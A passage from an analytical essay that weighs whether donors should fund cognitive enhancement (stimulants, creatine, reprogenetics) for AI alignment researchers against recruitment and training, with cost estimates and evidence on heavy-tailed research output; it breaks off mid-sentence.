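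A more basic limitation is that no such drug exists. The profile itself converts modafinil's trial results into a gain of about 1.5 IQ points, a tenth of what the model assumes.

For alignment, the profile is mainly useful as a contrast. It measures benefits by wages in the general population, which are a poor guide to the value of alignment research. Its result also depends heavily on the drug's price, because the $106 could instead go to someone very poor. For a researcher who costs $200,000 a year, cutting the price from $106 to $10 barely matters. Whether the drug is worth taking depends almost entirely on whether it improves research and whether it does any harm.

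### Health and judgment

A researcher who commented on Panickssery's post took amphetamines in his twenties. He used to answer sceptics with the story of Paul Erdős, an extraordinarily productive mathematician who took them almost every day for decades. The drug helped the commenter for a few months. Then low mood, fatigue and insomnia set in, so gradually that he took several more months to connect them with the drug. Several of his friends also experimented, and none thought it had turned out well.

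Another reader tried to replace sleep with caffeine and took a year to realise it was causing anxiety. Others warned of tolerance, in which the body adjusts to a drug and the same dose has less effect. One thought caffeine stops being useful after a couple of weeks, which would leave a regular user taking it just to feel normal.

These are anecdotes, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to leave a comment. But the case for stimulants also rests on anecdotes, and those are selected for success. A list of famous people who took amphetamines leaves out everyone who took them and burned out, and it can't show how many of the people on it would have succeeded without the drugs.

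Even a small risk of harm can outweigh the gain, because a researcher's time is expensive. If a drug adds 1% to output but carries a 2% chance each year of making the user lose six months of work, the expected loss is also 1%, which cancels the gain. For the $200,000 researcher, that loss is $2,000 a year, about 19 times the price of the modafinil. Nobody has good figures for the real risk over several years of use, and it surely differs between substances. Creatine is generally regarded as very safe, but *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance* found that 17% of participants reported side effects on creatine and 4% on placebo. Digestive trouble was the most common, and it is unlikely to make anyone lose six months of work.

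It is harder to put a dollar value on changes in judgment. One reader of Panickssery's post said that stimulants made him feel much more productive than they made him, and that he regularly lost three to six hours to a tangent he would otherwise have avoided. Another described a friend who took a stimulant every day at a start-up, then realised many months later that the company was going nowhere. A reader on LessWrong noted that some Parkinson's drugs that act on dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, have led patients to gamble compulsively, and worried that Adderall could have a milder effect on people's attitude to risk.

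This matters especially for researchers. The commenter who had taken amphetamines thought that a researcher's best ideas are probably a hundred times as important as the average one, and that his own best ideas had come after he cut his hours. Suppose a researcher has 99 ordinary ideas worth 1 each and one great idea worth 100, for a total of 199. A stimulant that produces 5% more ordinary work but makes the great idea 10% less likely lowers the expected total by about 2.5%, to 194.

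One defender on LessWrong answered the claim that stimulants suit execution better than exploration by noting that Erdős explored quite a lot, but he is a single example. Another argued that readers can weigh the evidence for themselves, as they do with advice to give away much of their income. A critic responded that stimulants carry more serious risks, which are harder for a reader to assess. The most persuasive reply came from the former amphetamine user, who said he would be much more optimistic about such strategies for people who are young, healthy and robust and who expect very powerful AI very soon; long-term harm matters less to a plan that covers only a few years.

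Researchers can try an enhancer and stop if it doesn't suit them. This works for a harm that appears in the first week, but works badly when the harm develops gradually over months and the expected gain is too small to notice.

### Prescriptions and pressure at work

Modafinil and amphetamines require a prescription, and the United States treats both as controlled substances, so a charity can't post them to its grantees. A doctor can prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but has to judge that it suits the patient. Bostrom and Sandberg count regulatory problems among the obstacles to new kinds of enhancement. Regulators in Britain and the United States license medicines to treat particular diseases, so drug companies have little incentive to test them on healthy people. Creatine, better sleep and exercise avoid these regulatory problems.

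Employers can also turn optional enhancement into an expectation. Palantir, a data-analytics company, has two vending machines of nicotine pouches in its Washington offices. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir and other tech companies are stocking offices with nicotine products*, writes that they are meant to raise productivity. Palantir pays for the pouches and offers them free to employees and guests over 21, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Tech Startups Are Handing Out Free Nicotine Pouches to Boost Productivity*. Alex Cohen, the founder of the start-up Hello Patient, bought a fridge of pouches for his office in Austin, but had to stop because he "accidentally got addicted", as quoted in Black Enterprise's *Move Over, Snacks!*.

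Alignment researchers may be unusually exposed to this pressure, since many depend on grants from the same few foundations. If one of those foundations offered to pay for stimulants, a researcher awaiting a grant renewal might wonder how refusing would look. Panickssery describes hard work as a costly signal of commitment, and once enough colleagues send that signal, the others have less choice about sending it. A foundation could reduce the pressure by paying an independent doctor who never reports which researchers came, but it could not stop managers from getting used to the longer hours.

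### Who would have paid anyway

A well-paid professional has reason to buy a $100-a-year enhancer that makes them even slightly better at their job, so it is unclear why a donor would need to pay for it. Grilo calculates that creatine is worth its price for anyone with a net income above $15,500, which implies an assumed benefit of about 0.8% of income. Almost every employed alignment researcher earns more than that, so if he is right, they should already be buying it.

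One answer is that researchers consider only their own benefit. Someone whose work improves by 1% does not get a 1% raise but still bears the side effects, so they may decline an enhancement that would be good for the world. This is a standard argument for subsidies, but it is weaker here than usual. Many alignment researchers chose the field because they care about its results, and an employer who wants more output has the same reason to pay for enhancement as the donor does.

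Another answer is that few people seem to use the drugs, which leaves room for more users. In a survey of students in Britain and Ireland, 6.2% had ever taken modafinil, 4% methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and 2% Adderall. But someone with a salary who declines a drug that costs $100 a year is probably worried about its safety, its legality or whether it works, and making the drug free would not address those concerns.

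If 30% of the 600 alignment researchers already take an enhancer that costs $105 a year, and free supply persuades another 3% to start, the donor pays for 198 people to gain 18 new users. That costs about $21,000 a year, or about $1,150 per new user, eleven times the enhancer's price. If the enhancer raises output by 1%, the gain is worth $2,000 per new user, so the argument from cheap small gains still holds. But even if the subsidy went well, the total gain would be only 0.18 researcher-years, or about two months of one person's work.

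### What a donor could add

A donor's money is more likely to make a difference where the researcher faces an obstacle other than price. One such obstacle may be access to medical care, which donors have paid for on a small scale. The *Vegan Nutrition Testing Project* (2023) used a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to test five vegans and near-vegans at the Lightcone Office, a shared workspace for people concerned with existential risk. *Lessons learned from offering in-office nutritional testing* describes a follow-up that covered 20 people and gave priority to those with fatigue. Treating deficiencies falls outside cognitive enhancement as defined here, but this is a rare case of a donor trying to raise output in this community by medical means.

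Testing cost about $270 per person, and the grant totalled a little under $25,000. Of the 13 people who shared their results, about 80% had low haemoglobin, iron stores or vitamin D. The organiser made a "wild-ass-guess" that the project had saved between one and ten people from anaemia or moderate iron deficiency, improving their lives and productivity by around 20% on average. If each gain lasted six months and everyone helped was an average alignment researcher, the grant bought between 0.1 and 1 researcher-year, at a cost of $25,000 to $250,000 per researcher-year.

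The lower end of that range looks like the safer estimate of research gained. The organiser estimated that catching one case of mild anaemia six months early would save 360 hours, based on having had anaemia once. But at least two participants were anaemic, and three months later neither had started treatment. The laboratory also forgot to run the iron-stores test for half of the participants. The organiser thought that probably fewer than half of the participants had acted on their results, and that following up in person would have helped. Testing existing researchers avoided the work of recruiting and training new ones, but it still required follow-up.

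Publishing information may have been more cost-effective than testing people directly. The organiser's blog post on iron deficiency quite possibly led more people to get tested than the project itself tested, and a post costs the same however many people read it.

Trials also produce information, but individual users have little reason to pay for them. Drug companies gain little from studying food supplements or old medicines in healthy people. The cause profile, written by a junior doctor, reports that a search of the database of the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, found no projects on enhancing healthy people. Donors can fill some of this gap, as Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, did when he suggested and funded the creatine trial.

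Without such funding, enthusiasts sometimes experiment on themselves. In *Null Results From An Orexin RCT* (2026), three people restricted their sleep and took either a placebo or orexin, a brain chemical that promotes wakefulness, without knowing which. They found no significant effect, but they stopped early because one of them could not sustain the sleep loss, and they lost another's sleep data to a faulty sync. Two described themselves as unproductive after at least some of the short nights, so the experiment used up working time. A commenter offered to help fund more work of this kind, and the team plans a larger trial without the forced sleep loss.

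A much more ambitious proposal, *Studying stimulants' and anti-depressants' long-term effects on productivity and health*, was submitted to the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. It describes a trial that would give healthy office workers either a drug or nothing for months or years, then compare their earnings or, for researchers, their publications or citations. The trial would also check for tolerance, worse performance on days without the drug, and effects on health and lifespan. The proposer hoped the results would help AI and biorisk researchers in particular, but was "not at all sure whether this is a good idea" and suspected that ethics boards might refuse it.

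A long trial could answer several of the health questions, but its published results would be available to everyone, including the people who make AI systems more powerful. Safety staff are a small minority at the leading AI companies, so a drug that sped up everyone there equally would mostly speed up work other than safety.

The trial would also be unlikely to detect the small gains that make enhancement look cheap. Suppose the standard deviation of researchers' yearly output equals its average. A 2% gain is then an effect size of 0.02, and a simple two-group trial would need about 39,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Measuring everyone's output beforehand would reduce that number, but it would still far exceed the 600 people in the field. Detecting a 20% gain would take only about 400 people per group.

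## The case for developing much stronger enhancement

Some people who have spent years on alignment think that neither a 2% nor a 20% gain in researchers' output would matter much. They believe the problem is too hard for the people now working on it, and that adding more people of similar ability wouldn't change that. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, hold this view. So does Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researched alignment for about a decade, much of it at MIRI, before turning to the genetics of intelligence. He concluded in *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) that "pouring more resources into the problem basically doesn't help at the moment".

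Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main worry is that researchers can't reliably tell whether a proposed solution would work. Alchemists, for example, were often sure they understood how to make gold. Scientists usually discover such mistakes by experiment, but a mistake with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might kill everyone before anybody could learn from it. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, so people can sometimes get a hard theory right without many failures first. Yudkowsky and Soares hope people one or two steps beyond Einstein could do so reliably. They don't expect AI to fill the gap, because an AI able to solve what the best researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and nobody could check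 its answer.

This argument relies on history and on slow progress so far, but progress may have been slow for other reasons, such as the field being young and having only 600 people. The argument also concerns one task, which *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* describes as solving alignment "on the first critical try". Someone who expects to learn from failures in weaker systems has less reason to accept the argument.

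### Output with a threshold

If they are right, researcher-years stop being a useful unit. Suppose that the average researcher has an ability of 1, the best has 2, and solving alignment takes somebody with 3:

- If output adds up, 600 researchers produce 600 units, and either 60 more researchers or a 10% gain for everyone raises the total to 660.
- If output has a threshold, 600 researchers solve nothing, nor do 660, nor do 600 whose best member has risen to 2.2.

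The donor then has to ask how much a payment raises the probability that anybody solves the problem at all. Recruitment can still help by finding a rare person who is already above the threshold, so a lot depends on how high the threshold is. On a bell curve, with a world population of 8.2 billion, the number of candidates falls very quickly:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above average | Equivalent IQ | People alive above it |
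|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | about 260,000 |
| 5 | 175 | about 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | about 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 0.01, so probably nobody |

(These are extrapolations. No IQ test measures ability that far out, and nobody knows that the bell curve holds there.)

The cheapest way to get more researchers at four standard deviations would be to persuade some of those 260,000 people to change jobs, but there is nobody at seven to persuade. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen aims for many people at seven because he thinks alignment requires solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He chose seven because he believes nobody alive is able enough, so the choice can't also be evidence for that belief.

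A donor who gives the threshold a 50% chance of existing should roughly halve the expected value of both recruitment and the enhancers available today. The ranking of those two options stays about the same, but a third option that is valuable mainly if the threshold exists becomes worth considering.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that strong methods are better than weak ones at producing exceptional people. In his *FAQ* on weak enhancement, he imagines a method that adds half a standard deviation and reaches a random 10% of the population. People with an IQ of 160 or more become about seven times as common among its users, which makes them 0.9 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 times as common in the whole population. A method that adds three standard deviations but reaches only 1% makes them 5,000 times as common among its users and about 50 times as common overall. Very roughly, he thinks, a weak method needs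 a hundred times as many users to have the same effect on the top of the distribution. He dismisses nootropics, brain training and good sleep as "weaksauce", but says he knows much less about weak methods than about genetics, and that a single good counterexample could overturn most of his argument.

### What strong enhancement would cost

Most of the upfront money for strong enhancement would be lost if the research failed. Benson-Tilsen favours reprogenetics, which would let parents choose among genetic variants for their future children. The weak form already exists. Couples using IVF can test their embryos and pick one with a favourable genetic score, which he says raises intelligence by close to half a standard deviation. The strong form would edit cells or put them through many rounds of selection before making a baby from one of them. Biologists still don't know how to give such a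 cell the chemical markings that a healthy embryo needs, which he calls the main bottleneck.

In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), he guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible within 5 to 10 years. The children would then need 15 to 20 years to grow up, so the first would begin research 20 to 30 years after the money arrived.

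The later cost per child looks modest. Benson-Tilsen estimates that one method would cost "very roughly" $100,000, about as much as MATS and its extension cost for one fellow. He expects it to achieve more than 10 standard deviations of selection on a genetic score. The score explains about 12% of the variation in intelligence, so its correlation with intelligence is √0.12, or a little over a third. The child would therefore gain about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

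An average couple's child would therefore have an expected IQ of around 150, far short of seven standard deviations above the mean. If such children varied as much as other people do, about one in 9,000 would reach that level, at a cost of roughly $900 million for each one who did. Better scores or exceptional parents would greatly reduce this cost, and parents might pay most of it themselves, since the same procedure could lower their children's risk of disease. But the estimate also assumes that the scores remain accurate far outside the range in which anyone has tested them.

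Editing adults' brain cells would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and it could start with people who already work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, which would take a researcher from three standard deviations above the mean to five or six. He gives no budget, and nobody can yet deliver the edits safely to enough of the brain. According to an answer to *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence*, a future child needs a few hundred edits to one cell, whereas an adult would probably need changes to billions of cells. Each experiment could also take months or years. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects adult methods to take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, though he says he would probably drop his own work to join one.

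Much less money than this is available. *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) describes a plan by the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give $2 million to $4 million this year to projects on human self-enhancement, with Benson-Tilsen as one of several advisers on the grants. At $4 million a year, spending $200 million would take 50 years. Academic laboratories and fertility companies also develop much of the same technology for other reasons. Their work reduces the amount donors would need to spend, but it also reduces the counterfactual gain from a donation.

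Benson-Tilsen answers that the field is so neglected that early money should go further. He asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third person working to accelerate human enhancement. Neglect is a good reason to look at the field, but people may also have stayed away because the work is hard and unpopular. Donors can currently fund the Berkeley Genomics Project, a two-person group he helps to run that organises conferences and writes about the technology. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* acknowledges that neither member trained as a biologist or geneticist, that regulation blocks much of the field, and that it is hard to say whether the work is tractable. In a funding request, *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, Benson-Tilsen expected that failure would most likely mean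 that nothing especially useful happened.

Some of the harm could fall on other people. A critic of *New cause area* thought reopening debates about any form of eugenics damaged the credibility of effective altruism's work in global health. Another pointed out that the inventors won't control how a government uses the technology. Benson-Tilsen says he opposes eugenic policies and wants parents to make the choices, but he agrees that a list of permitted uses can't settle these questions on its own. A donor who also funds global health should count some of this as a downside.

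### If advanced AI arrives first

Enhanced researchers can't help align an AI that somebody has already built. If advanced AI has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, the chance that it has not arrived after *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. For the 20 to 30 years that strong reprogenetics would take, this gives:

| Yearly chance of arrival | Not yet arrived after 20 years | Not yet arrived after 30 years |
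|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.1% |

The donor multiplies the project's value by one of these percentages, then by the chance that the method works. With a 5% yearly risk, a 20-year wait and a one-in-five chance of technical success, about 7% of the value remains. This discount takes very little from the value of recruits who start next year.

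Benson-Tilsen accepts this logic. In his *FAQ* on AI timelines, he writes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that can think through new problems as people do and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. But he argues that nobody should be more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive that soon, because today's models get most of their abilities from human examples and still lag behind people at forming new concepts. A 10% yearly chance of AGI gives a 79% chance within 15 years (1 − 0.9¹⁵), just under his limit. The bottom row applies to donors who expect AGI sooner than that.

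He also thinks the project has value on fairly short timelines. Suppose that work done now would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those dates. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 10%, it is about 1 point. Even a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a great deal. But these figures assume that the enhanced people succeed. If they had a one-in-five chance, the figures would fall to about 1 point and 0.2 points. He also doesn't say what a ten-year acceleration would cost, so the benefit per dollar can't be calculated.

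Slowing AI development would improve the odds much more. At a yearly risk of 10%, the chance of getting through a 25-year wait is 7%. If governments halted development for the first 20 of those years and the halt cut the risk to 1% a year, the chance would rise to 48%. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that strong enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They expect even a large number of enhanced researchers to need years or decades to solve the problem, and want to shut down the leading AI companies first. Benson-Tilsen also calls a pause the top priority, but he would fund enhancement with or without one. He argues that a pause eventually fails unless somebody uses the time to find a lasting solution.

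So even a donor who fully accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would probably fund efforts to secure a halt before funding enhancement. Enhancement would become more valuable as a halt became more likely.

### Longer training as an alternative

Gifted people could also become much better at alignment through education, but few programmes have trained people for longer than MATS and its extension. Students commonly spend three or four years on a first degree and two more on a master's, and we wouldn't expect a three-month physics course to show who could have become a great physicist. At MATS's extension rate, a donor could give 100 very able people five years of intensive alignment training for about $46 million in stipends. That is less than a quarter of Benson-Tilsen's lowest guess for the cost of strong reprogenetics, and the results would come at least 15 years sooner.

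Benson-Tilsen answers that new methods of thinking help but spread poorly, because nobody can observe another person's thoughts closely enough to copy or correct them. He also notes that education raises IQ scores, but it is unclear by how much, for how long, and how generally. If the threshold is at seven standard deviations, no amount of schooling is likely to get anyone over it. However, part of what looks like a limit on ability may be a lack of preparation, and long training would be a much cheaper way to find out.

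### What enhanced people would choose to do

A child born through reprogenetics might choose to work in a field other than alignment. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145, later revised to six or seven million, and observed that almost none of them work on AI risk. Even if all 600 technical alignment researchers were above that level, they would be only about one in 10,000 of those people. If enhanced people chose alignment at the same rate, it would take about 10,000 of them, at $100,000 each, to supply one researcher.

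In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that more intelligent people would find it easier to see where AI is heading, so a larger share of them should want to help. The millions of people with IQs above 145 offer little support for this so far, although the children he has in mind would be far more able and would grow up hearing the warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a smaller group of visibly altruistic people in a carefully designed institution. That would be possible with adult volunteers, but it is hard to reconcile with Benson-Tilsen's assumption that everyone should have access to enhancement. He defends universal access as both fairer and more realistic.

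Open access also means that capabilities researchers would benefit. Benson-Tilsen devotes most of *HIA and X-risk part 2* to this possibility and says some of the reasons give him real pause. Capabilities research pays better, and its researchers can test their ideas on working systems and divide the work among many people. Alignment depends more on patience and judgement, which a method aimed at IQ might not improve. Even speeding up both fields equally could do harm. If alignment needs 60 more years and AGI needs 30, doubling the speed of both means that alignment still takes twice as long as AGI, but AGI arrives 15 years earlier.

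He replies that smarter capabilities researchers would be more likely to recognise the danger and stop, that a world with millions of extra geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to build AGI, and that making AI safe takes more new ideas than making it dangerous. All three replies are plausible, but he gives no evidence of how large the effects would be. If enhanced people chose the same mix of jobs as the staff of the leading AI companies, with about 3% in safety, enhancement could easily do more harm than good.

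The threshold argument gives strong enhancement one advantage here. Benson-Tilsen thinks capabilities research can make good use of people who are somewhat smarter, while alignment mainly needs people who are extremely smart. If so, a weak enhancer available to everyone favours capabilities, and a very strong one favours alignment somewhat more. A halt would also help by closing the large projects that now attract talent. It would do less to limit theoretical work on new kinds of AI, which needs only ordinary computers. He expects enhancement to speed up that work more than most other research.

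## How unequal researchers' output is, and what follows

A 5% gain in output adds more research when the researcher is more productive. If one person does ten times as much useful work as another, a drug that raises the first person's output by 5% adds as much research as one that raises the second person's by 50%. Recruits also differ in how much they produce. So the comparison between enhancement and hiring depends on how unequal output is, and on whether a donor can tell in advance who will produce the most.

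### The evidence for a heavy tail

Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, gathered evidence from many occupations in 2021. Among the measures they call heavy-tailed, the top 1% account for anything from 4% to over 80% of the total. Most measures of research sit towards the lower end:

| Measure | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
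| Founders' equity in start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator | – | over 80% | median is zero |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, among more-cited authors | 51% | 26% | 16 |
| Career citations of physicists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% | 7.5 |
| Papers written by the same physicists | 24% | 4.0% | 3.8 |
| Output of cooks and similar workers | 31% | 3.7% | 1.7 |

The shares in the bottom row can't be right. They imply that the top 1% of cooks average 3.7 times the mean output, but Daniel and Todd also estimate that the best cook in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times as much as the median cook. The standard deviation they give for these jobs, 32% of the average, implies that the top 1% produce about 1.9% of output, half the share in the table. They warn that they weren't "maximally diligent" in checking their spreadsheets. The error matters because they use the cooks to argue that a heavy-tailed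 distribution can look much like an ordinary one. They compare the 4.0% of papers written by the top 1% of scientists with the 3.7% of meals made by the top 1% of cooks. After the correction, the top scientists' share is about twice the top cooks' share.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, make the stronger claim that individual performance generally follows a power law. Their largest study covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields and measured output as the number of articles each published in their field's top five journals over nine and a half years. A Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, fitted the data better than a bell curve in every field, with an average misfit of 23,888 compared with 44 trillion for the bell curve.

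The trillions mostly show how badly a bell curve fits such data. Researchers needed at least one article to enter the sample, so the counts start at one and lack the lower half that a bell curve would need. Fitting better than a bell curve doesn't show that a power law is the right alternative. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, think the extreme skew may come from what O'Boyle and Aguinis chose to count. The number of articles a researcher publishes in five journals also depends on editors and co-authors, and excellent work published in any other journal isn't counted.

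### Log-normal and power-law distributions

Output is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation above the median then multiplies output by the same factor. If that factor is about 2.7, a researcher two standard deviations above the median produces 7.4 times the median, and a researcher three standard deviations above produces 20 times. If output instead follows a power law, each doubling of output cuts the number of people who reach it by the same factor.

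Suppose that 6 of 600 researchers produce at least ten times the median. If output is log-normal, and its natural log has a standard deviation of 1, we should expect 0.8 people to produce at least twenty times the median and 0.07 to produce at least forty times. If output instead follows a power law in which each doubling leaves a quarter as many people, the expected numbers are 1.5 and 0.4. Nobody could distinguish these two distributions using data on 600 people, but the expected number of researchers at least forty times as productive as the median differs between them by a factor of five or six.

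Todd thinks log-normal distributions usually fit better than power laws, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026), tested both distributions on American academics in biology and computer science who had won federal research grants. The log-normal fitted adequately in both fields, and the power law failed in both. Biologists had a median of 16 awards, an average of 25 and a maximum of 213. For computer scientists, the figures were 8, 10 and 79.

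The ratio of average to median implies a log standard deviation of about 0.95 for the biologists and 0.63 for the computer scientists. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because alignment research is much more like computer science than laboratory biology. But grants may be a poor guide to output, since they measure reward, and the supply of money affects how evenly reward is spread. Zhukov and colleagues found a thinner tail among biologists who won their first awards between 1996 and 2000, when the budget of the National Institutes of Health was doubling, though a log-normal fitted that group almost as well.

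In the 1950s the physicist William Shockley suggested that output is so unequal because it is the product of several abilities, not their sum. Suppose that a good paper requires choosing a problem, solving it, noticing when an approach has failed, writing up the result and persuading others to use it. Someone who is 50% better at all five would produce 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as much, compared with 1.5 times if the abilities added up. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, so output tends towards a log-normal one. If five independent factors each have a log standard deviation of 0.45, their product has a log standard deviation of about 1.

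Zhukov and colleagues read the log-normal shape as a sign that skill has had a fair chance to accumulate, but a series of lucky breaks whose effects multiply produces the same shape.

### A field of 600

If researchers' output is log-normally distributed with a log standard deviation of 1, a researcher at the 99th percentile produces e^2.33, or about 10, times as much as the median researcher. The average output is e^0.5, or 1.65, times the median. About 69% of researchers produce less than the average, and the top tenth produce 39% of the total.

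In a field of 600 researchers, a 5% gain for everyone adds 30 researcher-years of output each year. The top 60 produce about 233 researcher-years between them, so a 5% gain for them alone adds about 12, which is nearly four times as much per person treated.

Targeting the most productive researchers makes sense only if the treatment is expensive. At $105 a year for modafinil, a donor convinced that it worked would offer it to everyone. Suppose medical supervision brought the cost to $10,000 a year, and a researcher-year is worth $200,000, which is what a nonprofit might spend on one. A 5% gain is then worth $10,000 on average, the same as the cost of the treatment. The gain is worth about $39,000 each for the top 60 researchers and about $6,800 each for the other 540, so the donor should treat only the top 60.

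The result is sensitive to the assumed inequality:

| Log standard deviation | 99th percentile ÷ median | Average ÷ median | Share of top 60 | Researcher-years from 5% for the top 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.13 | 22% | 6.5 |
| 0.65 (close to computer scientists' grants) | 4.5 | 1.24 | 26% | 7.9 |
| 0.85 (close to physicists' career citations) | 7.2 | 1.43 | 33% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.65 | 39% | 11.7 |
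| 1.5 | 33 | 3.1 | 59% | 17.6 |

Treating everyone adds 30 researcher-years in every row. Every row uses the same percentage gain for the best researchers as for everyone else, which may be wrong if the best researchers already work near their limit. With a log standard deviation of 1, a top researcher who gained only 1.3% would add no more than an average researcher who gained 5%.

### Ability, luck and position

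A donor can't use inequality that comes from luck, since last year's lucky researcher is no likelier than anyone else to be lucky next year. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), tried to separate the two using 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They modelled the citations a paper collects in ten years as a product:

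citations = Q × p

In this model, each scientist has a *Q* that stays constant through their career, while *p* is luck, drawn anew for each paper from a distribution that all scientists share. The number of papers also varies between scientists. On the log scale, Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.93 for luck, 0.21 for *Q* and 0.33 for the number of papers.

Luck therefore accounts for about 80% of the variance in a single paper's citations (0.93 ÷ 1.14), but it largely averages out over a career of dozens of papers. Daniel and Todd conclude that career totals then differ mainly because of *Q*. Based on the estimated variances, however, the number of papers appears to contribute more (0.33) than *Q* does (0.21).

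The number of papers a scientist writes matters much less for the success of their best paper. In the model, someone with a *Q* of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect their most cited paper to collect 30 citations, while someone with a *Q* of 10 can expect 250. Doubling the number of papers raises the first figure by 7 and the second by a little over 50, an increase of about a fifth to a quarter. If progress in alignment comes from a few outstanding results, an enhancer that only lets people write more papers would help less than the rise in their output suggests.

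Sinatra and colleagues also tested a model in which scientists differ only in luck and in how much they publish, but it failed to reproduce the real pattern of highly cited papers. *Q* was fairly stable: for 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the estimates from the two halves of a career differed by no more than chance would explain. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) finds that the *Q* model also reproduces careers in several creative fields.

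The timing of a scientist's best work is close to random. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies this by letting a person's *Q* rise for a limited period. A streak can begin at any point, but a scientist's best papers tend to come close together. A donor choosing whom to support might therefore give recent work extra weight.

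It is less clear that *Q* measures ability. Sinatra and colleagues could not find where *Q* comes from, and they note that the model would look the same if *Q* reflected a scientist's education, institution or field. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an updated version of an older model based on copying could explain the pattern without talent. In the older model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers that already have citations collect more. The older model's predictions conflicted with Sinatra and colleagues' data, so the case for pure luck depends on the update.

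Position clearly matters for funding. Williams reports in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* that applicants who narrowly missed an important early-career grant won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who narrowly got it, even though the two groups had almost the same scores. Part of the gap arose because those who missed the grant were less likely to apply for others afterwards.

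For enhancement, it may not matter whether a researcher is productive because of talent or because of a good laboratory, since a researcher who takes the drug still works in the same laboratory. But it matters a great deal if the laboratory's fame attracts citations without improving the work. Recruitment is more affected by the difference between talent and surroundings, because a physicist who excelled with good colleagues and equipment may not excel at a new alignment nonprofit. Daniel and Todd mention a book on star performers that argues such surroundings matter more than people assume.

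### Picking top performers in advance

Early publications help predict later ones. *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that researchers in Poznań tracked 320,564 scientists who had published for at least 25 years, and found that only a tiny number of low performers ever reached the top. But the study defined "early" as the 5th to the 14th year after a first publication, and it left out everyone who quit science before 25 years. *Huge career analysis finds keys to productivity* (Tay, 2026) adds that scientists in larger teams are more likely to reach the top tenth, which partly reflects their position.

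Sinatra and colleagues estimated *Q* from a physicist's first 20 papers and used it to predict the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. After 40 papers, 71% of the scientists were within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with about 95% for a well-calibrated forecast. Daniel and Todd put the failure rate at about 40% for scientists who go on to write more than 70 papers. The method is also slow, because each paper needs ten years to collect its citations. Judging someone by their first six years of work therefore takes sixteen years.

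Few alignment researchers have a record that long, and a typical fellowship applicant has almost none. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, find that past performance is an informative but imperfect guide even for established scientists. Anyone selecting newcomers has to rely on other evidence.

Some of these signs predict later success surprisingly well. Daniel and Todd cite a study of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications later in life and 4.5% more citations. At that rate, ten extra points correspond to about 55% more citations. The link was almost as strong among people who competed in the same year and earned their doctorates at the same university, so access to a better university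 doesn't explain it. A commenter on their post pointed to a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with its highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with its lowest rating did. Another commenter thought the assessors could spot the top 2% but could hardly rank the next 18%.

The evidence on how well intelligence tests predict performance is less settled for jobs in general. Daniel and Todd found estimates of the correlation ranging from 0.22 to 0.65, depending largely on how psychologists correct for unreliable measurements and for samples that exclude weak candidates.

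The log-normal example can show what such correlations are worth. If a predictor has a correlation *r* with the logarithm of output, and *σ* is the log standard deviation, the tenth of people who score highest on it produce this share of the total:

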